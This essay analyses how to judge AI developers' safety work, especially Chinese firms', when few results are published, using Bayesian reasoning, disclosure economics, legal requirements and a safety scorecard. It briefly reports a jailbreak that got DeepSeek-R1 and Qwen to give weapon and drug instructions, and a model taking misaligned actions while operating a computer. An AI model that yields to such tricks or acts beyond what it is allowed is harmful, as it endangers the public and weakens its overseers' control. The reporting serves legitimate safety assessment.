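# Judging an AI developer's safety work when little of it is published in English

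## What developers publish about safety, and the two mistakes readers make

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train large AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision). Before releasing a new model, many developers also try to find out what harm it could do and make that harm less likely. People outside the company learn about this work mostly from documents the company chooses to publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports in English for some of their major models, while Chinese developers publish much less.

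The size of the gap depends on whether one counts models or companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express's *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, not general statements that a company had tested its models. It gave no comparable figure for American developers. The gap looks smaller when one counts companies. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, found that five of China's ten leading AI firms reported some safety results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

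Three Chinese developers often come up in arguments over such figures. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the trading firm High-Flyer, surprised Silicon Valley with its R1 model in January 2025, as ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) recounts. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a spin-off of Tsinghua University that makes the GLM models. The June 2026 version of GLM drew comparisons with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The technology group Alibaba makes the Qwen models, which developers around the world use, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. All three companies have released models with open weights, so anyone can download those models and the developer cannot take them back.

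### Practice, record and publication

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce the harm its models may cause, such as running tests, building safeguards, and delaying or restricting releases. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes, for example, that several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

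Developers record their safety practices in test logs, internal memos and reports to regulators, most of which are never made public. These records can be large. In 2023, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, released an early draft standard called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. It required a provider to check its service against every provision, write "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" beside each, and attach evidence. The provider then had to give the results to the regulator with the filing (备案) it made before launching the service. A company that did all this would have given the regulator a long file in Chinese, but might have published nothing about it on its English website.

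The public sees only what a developer publishes, which may be part of its safety record or a summary of it. One of the two kinds of document that matter most here is the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to certain steps if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the usual example. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a late-2025 post on the forum LessWrong, described the policy as covering two categories: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI that can do AI research by itself. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, together with an analysis that applied it to several models.

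Developers publish a system card, or model card, with a particular model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI's September 2026 results for GPT-6 Astra are typical. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that, in an internal test of the model's behavior when operating a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes (cases where it did something it was not supposed to do) fell from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4%. OpenAI also admitted that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. A system card contains a developer's claims about an existing model, unlike a framework, which contains promises about future models, but both are distinct from the safety work itself.

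### No document, therefore no work

The first mistake is to conclude that a company does no safety work because it has published no safety framework or system card in English. Few people say this outright, and more often they become surer of it over time.

When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the newsletter Transformer reported that the company "does not appear to have conducted any predeployment safety testing". The article, *The problem with DeepSeek*, based this on the model's system card, which mentioned no such tests. The writer, Shakeel Hashim, added that DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing them, and that outsiders had no way to know. That describes the evidence fairly, but the same article later refers to DeepSeek's "apparent negligence". In July 2026, Hashim wrote in Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* that Chinese companies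 have "much worse safety practices than their American counterparts". He may well be right, but he gave no evidence alongside the claim and left out his earlier caveat about unpublished tests.

The LessWrong post takes a firmer line. Its writer, who co-authored a paper on Chinese AI regulation, states that leading Chinese companies neither test new models for dangerous capabilities before release nor follow published safety policies. A footnote mentions an anonymous source who claims that DeepSeek does run such tests but doesn't talk about them. The writer gives less than a one-in-five chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests. This estimate is more careful than the statement in the main text, which would be false if DeepSeek ran even mediocre tests in-house.

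News reports make the same mistake more quickly. In December 2025, Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* placed DeepSeek and Alibaba among the "worst offenders" in safety practices, based on a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit (whose *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to DeepSeek, the American xAI and the French Mistral). One finding behind the headline was that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no publicly available safety framework, which describes only what the companies had published.

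SemiAnalysis warned its readers that failing to find a result reflects only the documents it examined and does not prove that nobody ran a test, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Developers can also publish safety results late. DeepSeek's safety report on R1 came out in a supplement to a *Nature* article, months after the model's release.

The inference matters because people base policy on it. Hashim argued in December that doubts about DeepSeek's testing strengthen the case for American companies to race ahead and for Washington to restrict AI chip exports to China. In July he cited the "much worse" practices as a reason for such controls. A policy of slowing down also relies on assumptions about Chinese practice. American companies cannot slow down alone, as Chan (2026) points out in *China is scared of AI*, so any agreement to slow down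 depends on what Chinese developers would actually do.

### A document, therefore the work

The second mistake goes the other way. A developer publishes a policy or signs a pledge, and readers take the promised work as done.

At a 2024 international summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to search their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety structures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign there, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a very similar set of commitments at home. Readers can easily mistake a signature for evidence that a company does safety testing. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and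 called compliance in the rest of the world patchy.

A reader objected in a comment under that article that DeepSeek and other companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the December commitments. If so, this is a useful correction about what the companies have published. It is weaker evidence of what they did, because the companies were reporting on their own compliance.

The same goes for DeepSeek's general description of its work. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* reports that the company says it carries out safety assessments and red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) throughout development. Dismissing that statement because it is not a system card would be a version of the first mistake, and treating it as proof would be the second. Readers can try to check the claim, but it is vaguer than a test result for a named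 model, which would at least give outsiders something to reproduce.

### Two kinds of harm and one Chinese word

"Safety work" can also mean different kinds of work. Content safety concerns whether a model's outputs are illegal, offensive, discriminatory or politically forbidden. Frontier risks are severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over the system. To test content safety, a tester samples answers and counts the bad ones. The TC260 draft did this with a "qualified rate", the percentage of samples free of all 31 risks on its list. For frontier risks, a developer needs a dangerous-capability test, which measures whether a model could contribute to the harm at all, even if it normally refuses to. A model could score perfectly on a content safety test because it declines every question about pathogens, and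 still be able to give dangerous help once somebody removes the refusals.

Chinese law mostly concerns the first kind. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) says that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. The rules cover more than censorship, since the TC260 list also includes algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information. Frontier risks appear in the separate AI Safety Governance Framework. Its second version, published in September 2025, discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. A third version followed in September 2026, and according to SemiAnalysis it still creates no mandatory duties that depend on a model's capability. NDTV likewise reports that no Chinese law requires a developer to test whether its model could help make chemical or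 biological weapons. So a missing report on content tests tells a reader little about a service that had to pass such tests before launch, but readers cannot assume that the law also made the developer test for biological risk.

Translation blurs this further, because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", and translators render it differently. The TC260 standard's own English title is "Basic security requirements". The translators at Georgetown University wrote "safety" instead, reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from a newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI, uses "safety/security".

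Translating the term as either "safety assessment" or "security assessment" can mislead. An English reader who learns that a Chinese company has passed a "safety assessment" may picture experts probing a model for help with weapons, when the assessors were largely checking for forbidden content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes this complaint about standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety, arguing that they write information control into the rules. "Security assessment" tends to cause the opposite error. It suggests firewalls or state secrets, so a reader looking for safety work may skip a document that covers discrimination and privacy. Readers can avoid both errors by ignoring the term and looking for the list of risks that the testers checked.

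### The dispute of February 2026

In February 2026 the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that Chinese industry insiders rejected Western criticism, saying that the country's companies are reducing AI risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens. The Malaysian daily The Star also ran the article, under the title *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*.

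This defence has some merit. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, psychological dependence on chatbots and harm to children than about an AI that escapes control, and most new models for the public must be registered with the government and pass a series of tests. Anyone who looks only for voluntary documents in English will miss what this compulsory system produces in Chinese. Even reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scorecard commended China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, and judged that they give Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability on some indicators than Western firms have. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, later offered a different defence. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating, according to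 The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

Critics answer that heavy regulation has not produced safe models. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that staff at the China Media Project got DeepSeek-R1 to give accurate instructions for making anthrax, fentanyl and napalm. They got the same from Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max with a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after a single such prompt. Other critics object to secrecy. Many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests, Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, and Z.ai took down a public list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, announcing that future findings would go through state databases. Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, also said on a podcast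 that the race to catch up with the United States has crowded out safety work and that most computing power goes into training, according to tech360.tv's AI-assisted summary, *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*.

The insiders' objection is a good response to a demand for a particular type of English document, but not to a question about biological weapons. The Chinese government's own framework lists that risk, so the concern can hardly be purely Western. The critics' experiments show that the safeguards on two released products were weak, but not that nobody had tested them. DeepSeek had measured the weakness the critics found. Lingua Sinica itself cites DeepSeek's technical papers, which report that such tricks worked on the company's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

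## How much a missing document should count

### Stating what is missing

An assessor should first write down which practice is missing from the public record, for which model, and over what period. "DeepSeek doesn't publish safety tests" is too vague, because it could refer to content safety or biological weapons, to R1 or V3.2, and to the weeks before a release or the year after it. A single document could refute a narrower claim, such as "No public result of a biological-weapons test on DeepSeek-V3.2, run before its release in December 2025."

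The same note should record where the assessor looked, in which languages, and when. For a Chinese developer, a reasonable search covers the model's download page, the technical report and its appendices, the company's Chinese website and social media accounts, journal articles, and the regulators' public lists. Silence on a practice then means that this search found no public statement about it. The date matters because developers can publish documents late, as DeepSeek did with its safety report on R1.

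### The rule and a first example

How far silence should move an assessor depends on a comparison. How often do developers that do the work stay silent, and how often do developers that don't do it stay silent? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses this most simply in odds. (A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1.)

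posterior odds = prior odds × P(silence | practice) / P(silence | no practice)

The prior odds are what the assessor believed before the search, and the posterior odds are what they should believe after it. P(silence | practice) is the probability of finding nothing if the developer does the work, and P(silence | no practice) is the probability if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Silence is strong evidence against the practice if this ratio is far below 1, but almost no evidence if it is close to 1.

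Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so the prior probability that a developer tests is 50%. Of the 100 that don't test, 98 publish nothing on the subject, and two publish something vague enough that readers mistake it for a result. If only 5 of the 100 testers publish nothing, then 5 of the 103 silent developers test, and a developer's silence lowers the probability that it tests from 50% to about 5%. If 70 of the testers publish nothing, then 70 of the 168 silent developers test, and the probability is still about 42%.

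The table gives the probability that a silent developer tests, for other starting points. It keeps the silence rate of non-testers at 98%.

| Prior probability of testing | 5% of testers silent | 30% silent | 70% silent | 95% silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 7% | 15% | 20% |
| 50% | 5% | 23% | 42% | 49% |
| 80% | 17% | 55% | 74% | 79% |

The results change from left to right across the table only because the silence rate among companies that run tests changes. The rate among companies that run no tests is 98% in every cell. People who conclude that a silent company does no work usually have the 98% in mind. They reason that a company with no tests would publish none, but they leave out how often companies that do run tests also publish none.

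A poor search makes a missing document weaker evidence, just as a secretive developer does. In the earlier case, 95 of 100 testers publish. If the assessor reads only English websites and so finds 60% of the published documents, they will find 57 of the 95, and 43 testers will seem to have published nothing. The probability that a developer that seems to have published nothing does run tests is then about 30%, compared with 5% after a complete search.

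An assessor can also easily count one piece of evidence several times. If an assessor finds no test results for five models from the same company and applies the 70% likelihood ratio five times, the probability of testing falls from 50% to about 16%. That would be right if the company decided separately each time whether to publish. If it habitually publishes no such results, the other four missing results add little evidence, and the probability stays near 42%.

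### Arguments from silence

Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that some arguments from ignorance (nobody has shown that it's true, so it's false) are ordinary inductive reasoning. Logic textbooks list the argument as a fallacy, but Oaksford and Hahn held that the textbook examples are weak only because of their particular premises and conclusions. The absence of observed side effects is a decent reason to think a drug safe if it has been through many careful trials, but not if nobody has run one.

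The philosopher of science Elliott Sober argues that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," taken literally, is wrong whenever the evidence was more likely to be found if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Failing to find it must then lower the hypothesis's probability, if only slightly. His main example is fossils. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate forms once lived, and finding a fossil of one strongly supports common ancestry. Failing to find one counts against it only slightly, because few animals fossilize and people have searched few of the rocks. Sober also discusses a fishing net with holes so wide that small fish always escape. A catch of large fish from that net is no evidence about whether the lake has small ones. Similarly, an English-only search would miss Chinese documents even if they existed, so finding none is no evidence that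 there are none.

Historians sometimes argue that an event didn't happen because a source doesn't mention it. Timothy McGrew's article "The Argument from Silence" (2014) analyses this reasoning in Bayesian terms, and its strength depends mostly on how likely the source would have been to mention the event if it had happened. The writer had to know about the event and think it worth including, and the text had to survive and reach the historian. For an AI company, the people who write the public report have to know about the tests and decide to include them, and the assessor has to find the report. If each of these three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time, and the assessor finds no mention of testing for nearly half of the companies that did it.

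Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, applies a Bayesian approach to a Victorian dispute over the New Testament. In *Supernatural Religion* (1874), Walter Cassels doubted the early date of the gospels, partly because the church historian Eusebius recorded so few early quotations from them. The scholar J. B. Lightfoot replied that Eusebius had set out to record quotations from disputed books, and that nobody disputed the gospels. Lightfoot checked this against surviving early Christian writings and found that Eusebius had left out quotations from undisputed books. This is a good way to estimate a silence rate, which is how often a source leaves out true things, because it uses cases where the truth is already known. The same check is possible for Chinese developers, because the law requires some of them to run tests whether or not they write about the results.

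How much a missing document should count also depends on the developer's motives. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Madsen and Yousefi, two psychologists at the London School of Economics, ask why people take a failure to deny an accusation as a confession. They answer that a silent source often wants its audience to believe something but also has to be accurate, so it stays silent because it doesn't think the convenient statement is true. This explanation fits a company that badly wants to tell customers "we tested for this and found no danger" but can't do so honestly. It fits less well if the company would rather its audience didn't think about biological weapons at all, since it would then stay silent even if its tests had found no danger.

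### When silence reveals bad news

Economists have a stronger argument against silent companies. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, everyone with something to disclose discloses it, and an audience can safely assume the worst about anyone who doesn't.

Suppose four developers have all tested their models and have safety scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the safest. Customers know that each company has a different one of these scores, but not which company has which. A company can publish its true score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If nobody publishes, customers treat every company as a 2.5, the average. The companies with 3 and 4 are better than that, so they publish. Customers then know that the two silent companies have 1 and 2, and treat each as a 1.5, so the company with 2 publishes too. Only the company with 1 is left, and customers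 can tell its score even though it hasn't published. Smith gives the general proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and it rests on the same step: the best member of any silent group is above the group's average, so it has a reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

An AI developer's silence would count heavily against it if several conditions held. Customers have to know that the company has a result. Publishing has to be free, and readers have to be able to trust what is published. The company has to care what its readers think, and the readers have to agree on what a good result is and draw the right conclusion from silence. Few of these conditions fully hold for dangerous-capability tests in China.

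The simplest complication is that publishing has a cost. Suppose companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing costs a company the equivalent of 20 points in staff time or in secrets lost to rivals. Smith shows that companies then publish only if they score above a threshold T, where T minus the cost equals the average score of everyone below T. Here T is 40, because 40 minus 20 is 20, the average of the scores from 0 to 40. Silence is still a bad sign, but the silent companies now include mediocre ones as well as terrible ones. If the cost reaches 50 points, no company publishes, and readers can learn nothing from a company's silence.

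Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information even when its release wouldn't hurt the company's future earnings. In the model that economists took from this paper, outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to disclose, and a manager with nothing has no way to prove it. Write p for the share of companies that have no result, μ for the average score, and F(T) for the share of scores below the threshold. The threshold is then the score that readers expect from a silent company:

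T = [p × μ + (1 − p) × F(T) × (average score below T)] / [p + (1 − p) × F(T)]

Suppose again that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that 25 of every 100 companies have run no tests. The threshold is then 33. Of the 75 companies that tested, the 25 that scored below 33 publish nothing, so readers can't tell them from the 25 that never tested. Readers expect an average score of 50 from the untested companies and 17 from the low scorers, which gives 33 for the silent companies overall. Half of the silent companies have run tests. The earlier rule gives the same answer, because prior odds of 3 to 1 that a company has tested, multiplied by 1/3 (the share of testers that stay silent) over 1 (the share of non-testers that do), give odds of 1 to 1.

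Dye's model fits DeepSeek better than the four-company example does, because outsiders don't know whether DeepSeek has results. The model still isn't reassuring, because the testers in the silent half are the ones whose results were bad. It is also too favorable to companies that never tested, because it assumes their products are average. A company that never looked for a dangerous capability has had no reason to fix one. If readers took that into account, they would think worse of silence, and more testers would publish. The silent companies may also include some with unclear results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive, and who can therefore stay silent about a bad result and let buyers suppose it was inconclusive.

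Companies with excellent results may also keep quiet about them. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Philip Bond and Yao Zeng of the University of Washington consider a company that doesn't know what its audience wants. An investor may like news that a tax authority or a regulator would dislike. These audiences disagree most about extreme results, which makes those results the riskiest to publish. A cautious company therefore keeps quiet about a very high or very low result, while companies in the middle publish theirs. Bond and Zeng cite studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene grades. An AI developer that finds a serious biological risk and builds a good safeguard against it has an extreme result in this sense, because safety researchers abroad would admire the work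 but a regulator at home might question why the developer built the model.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this theory, which assumes clever companies and clever readers, on people in a laboratory. A "sender" saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a "receiver" or withhold it, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. If unravelling worked perfectly, senders would show every number from 2 upwards and receivers would guess 1 when shown nothing. Instead, senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers guessed too high when shown nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

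People in the laboratory read too little into silence, which is a problem for the view that the usual mistake is to read too much into it. People who judge AI developers get hardly any feedback that would teach them to do better. However, the receivers in the laboratory had an advantage over them, because they knew there was a number behind every blank.

### Why a developer that tests might publish nothing

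How many developers run safety tests without publishing the results depends on what they would gain and lose by publishing. Several of the usual explanations for why Chinese developers don't publish are plausible, but some of them are also reasons to doubt that the tests took place.

One explanation for missing results is that developers send them to the government. Chinese providers of public chatbots file their security assessments with regulators before launch, and a company that has already satisfied the regulators who can block its product may see no point in publishing the results too. This explains missing content-safety results very well. It explains missing results on biological weapons much less well, since no Chinese law requires developers to test for that risk, and regulators may not have a report either.

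A document may also be missing for political reasons. Chang and Hsiao write in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that Chinese companies avoid publicizing risks because a model with a reputation for danger has trouble with regulators and investors at home. They cite Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, for the contrast with OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish risk assessments partly to help raise money. They also report, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek carried out a frontier-risk evaluation and kept the results to itself, as we would expect if this explanation is right. But a company that fears a written finding could more easily avoid one by skipping the test.

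The lack of a legal duty also has two opposing effects. If no law requires a company to publish, one that has tested loses nothing by staying silent, so a missing document is weaker evidence that it didn't test. But if the law doesn't require testing either, fewer companies will have tested, which makes it more likely that a company with no published document did no testing.

The same is true of small teams. Turning an internal spreadsheet into a document that outsiders can follow takes days or weeks from people who could be working on the next model, which is a greater burden for a laboratory with three safety researchers than for one with a hundred. But three researchers also run fewer tests. Suppose that learning about a developer's tiny safety team raises an assessor's estimate of the silence rate among such testers from 5% to 70%, and lowers the prior probability that the developer tests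 from 50% to 20%. The probability that this silent developer tests then rises from 5% to 15%. An assessor who changed the silence rate but forgot to lower the prior would get 42%.

A company may also hold back details because its rivals read what it publishes. A good dangerous-capability report shows how capable the model is in biology or hacking, and sometimes how the company got it to perform that well. Smith's lecture describes similar behavior in other industries, where firms black out parts of the contracts they have to file with the American securities regulator, and managers refuse to answer analysts' questions about amounts and places. A detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could also help someone who wants to do harm. These two concerns justify leaving out details, but they don't explain why a company would withhold the bare statement that it ran a biological-weapons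 test on a certain model in a certain month. An assessor should count the absence of that statement more heavily than the absence of a full report.

### What American and European law makes developers publish

American companies used to publish safety reports entirely by choice. The law now requires some of this reporting, which changes what readers can infer from both a published report and a missing one.

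California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a model. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) addresses "catastrophic risk", which covers help with mass-casualty weapons, serious cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The law does not cover content safety in the Chinese sense.

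New York's RAISE Act and most provisions of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though SB 315's framework and audit duties don't start until 1 January 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the core duties in the three states as closely similar. Most of them apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. Unlike the other two states, Illinois will also require large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

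The European Union's AI Act placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later. It covers any company that offers such a model in Europe, wherever the company is based. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, and it binds only the companies that sign it. For the most capable models, signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, and send both to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish summaries only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

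| | Whom it binds | In effect | What the public sees | What only officials see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2026 | Framework and a transparency report for each new model | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | Duties close to California's | Incident reports |
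| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Framework, transparency reports, information on audits | Regular confidential risk assessments; incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model reports |

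Even these transparency laws leave much of the record with officials. In Illinois, large developers will send the state a confidential risk assessment every three months, or on another agreed schedule, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the European code, a company can submit a complete framework to Brussels without publishing it. The French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a framework. Some documents in Springfield and Brussels will therefore also be "filed with the regulator", an explanation that an American reader might dismiss as an excuse when it comes from a Chinese developer.

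For a company that these laws cover, a missing document now counts for much more. A large developer that releases a frontier model in California and publishes nothing on catastrophic risk is either breaking the law or has no assessment to summarize, so roughly the 5% column of the table is a fair starting point. A published document is slightly weaker evidence than it was when publication was voluntary, because companies that would not have chosen to publish now have to. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that a developer in Illinois can meet the basic reporting duty inside an ordinary system card. The Future of Life Institute noticed that five American developers published or expanded their frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some of the difference between American and Chinese publication in 2026 is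 therefore due to legal requirements rather than conscience.

The American laws can apply to Chinese developers because their thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, not nationality. Alibaba's revenue is far above the limit, but the computing threshold is harder to cross. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1, gives 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text and 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. Later Chinese models may be closer to it or past it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, since developers release the same models across the country. The practical pressure is weaker on a company in Hangzhou that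 lets anyone download its weights. An assessor should check whether a given model crosses the thresholds before treating a missing report as a broken legal duty.

### The objection from English technical reports

The best argument against these excuses is that Chinese developers already publish long technical reports in English, often more detailed than anything OpenAI releases. DeepSeek's report on V3 runs to more than fifty pages and covers the model's design, the numerical methods that made training cheap, and the number of processor hours it took. A company that can explain all that in English can add a page on biological weapons risks. By this argument, if the page is missing, the company probably had nothing to report.

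The objection is correct about language. Neither translation nor a general dislike of publishing can explain why a paragraph is missing from a report that already exists. Adding one also takes almost no work, so a small team is mostly not an excuse. An assessor who assumed that 95% of testers stay silent because "they just don't publish in English" should lower that estimate.

How much a missing document should count against a developer is harder to settle. A technical report is written for engineers, customers and possible recruits, and it advertises what the model can do. Developers have often left out safety results even when they had safety work to describe. DeepSeek's original report on R1, from January 2025, contains no safety test results, even though DeepSeek had done safety training and measured at least one of its effects. The report mentions this training only to explain why R1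 did worse than V3 on a set of factual questions in Chinese. According to the report, the training made R1 refuse some of the questions, and without it R1 would have scored above 70%.

Lightfoot's method gives a broader check. China requires content tests for public chatbots, so an outsider can be fairly sure that those products had some testing. Yet technical reports rarely include content-safety results. SemiAnalysis found safety results for fewer than 4% of the Chinese models it counted. Many of those models never became public services and so never needed the tests, so the count can't show exactly how often developers run tests without publishing the results. But such a low figure makes it unlikely that Chinese developers usually publish the tests they run.

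The comparison has a weakness. Content tests are routine paperwork, and a high score partly measures how well a model avoids politically forbidden subjects, which does little to attract customers abroad. A clean result on biological weapons would do more to attract foreign business customers, so developers that test for this should be readier to publish it. It seems defensible to assume that between 40% and 80% of Chinese developers that run dangerous-capability tests publish nothing about them. If we start from a 50% probability that a developer runs these tests, its silence lowers that to between about 29% and 45%. Someone who started out undecided should therefore lean towards thinking that the tests didn't happen, but the probability is still far above the 5% that a flat statement like "they don't test" would need.

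The objection has more force against a developer that already publishes some safety results. Suppose the safety section of a technical report has figures for how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it resists tricks, but nothing on weapons or cyberattacks. The developer had the space, the staff and the willingness to discuss safety in public. Political caution or fear of helping an attacker could still explain the gap, but the other excuses no longer apply. An assessor should therefore use a lower silence rate for that developer than for one that never writes about safety.

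## How public scorecards treat missing documents

Most readers hear about a developer's missing documents from a scorecard, a published rating of developers' safety or transparency whose makers rely mainly on public documents. The Future of Life Institute publishes a prominent one, the AI Safety Index, twice a year. DeepSeek got an F in the July 2026 edition. Much of that F comes from table cells where the institute's staff found nothing to write, though readers will naturally take it as a verdict on how carefully DeepSeek tests its models.

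### How the index works

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud (the Alibaba division that develops Qwen). The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, which they grouped into six domains. The domains are Risk Assessment (tests for dangerous capabilities), Current Harms (benchmark scores and known incidents), Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing.

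Most of the evidence came from system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports. On 20 April the institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about things they seldom publish, such as whistleblower protections and the terms on which outsiders test their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each taking the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights, so a reviewer could let one indicator decide a whole domain. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4.0, a D 1.0 and a D- 0.7. Judging by the published scores, the institute appears to round down, so any average below 0.7 would become an F.

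| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | No |

A domain can therefore be graded F even when the reviewers disagree. DeepSeek has an F in four domains and a D- in two. Its overall score is 0.47, so the four F domains must average at least about 0.2, which means at least one reviewer gave it a grade above F in one of them.

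### From an empty cell to an F

One of the six indicators in Risk Assessment is whether a company tests a model for dangerous capabilities before release. The institute's staff looked for the answer in model cards and wrote what they found in a grading sheet, with a row for each type of risk and a column for each company. In the row for biological and chemical risk, Anthropic's long cell on Claude Opus 4.7 records, among other things, that nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed the model for help with known weapons. The cells for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 contain only "Not Mentioned".

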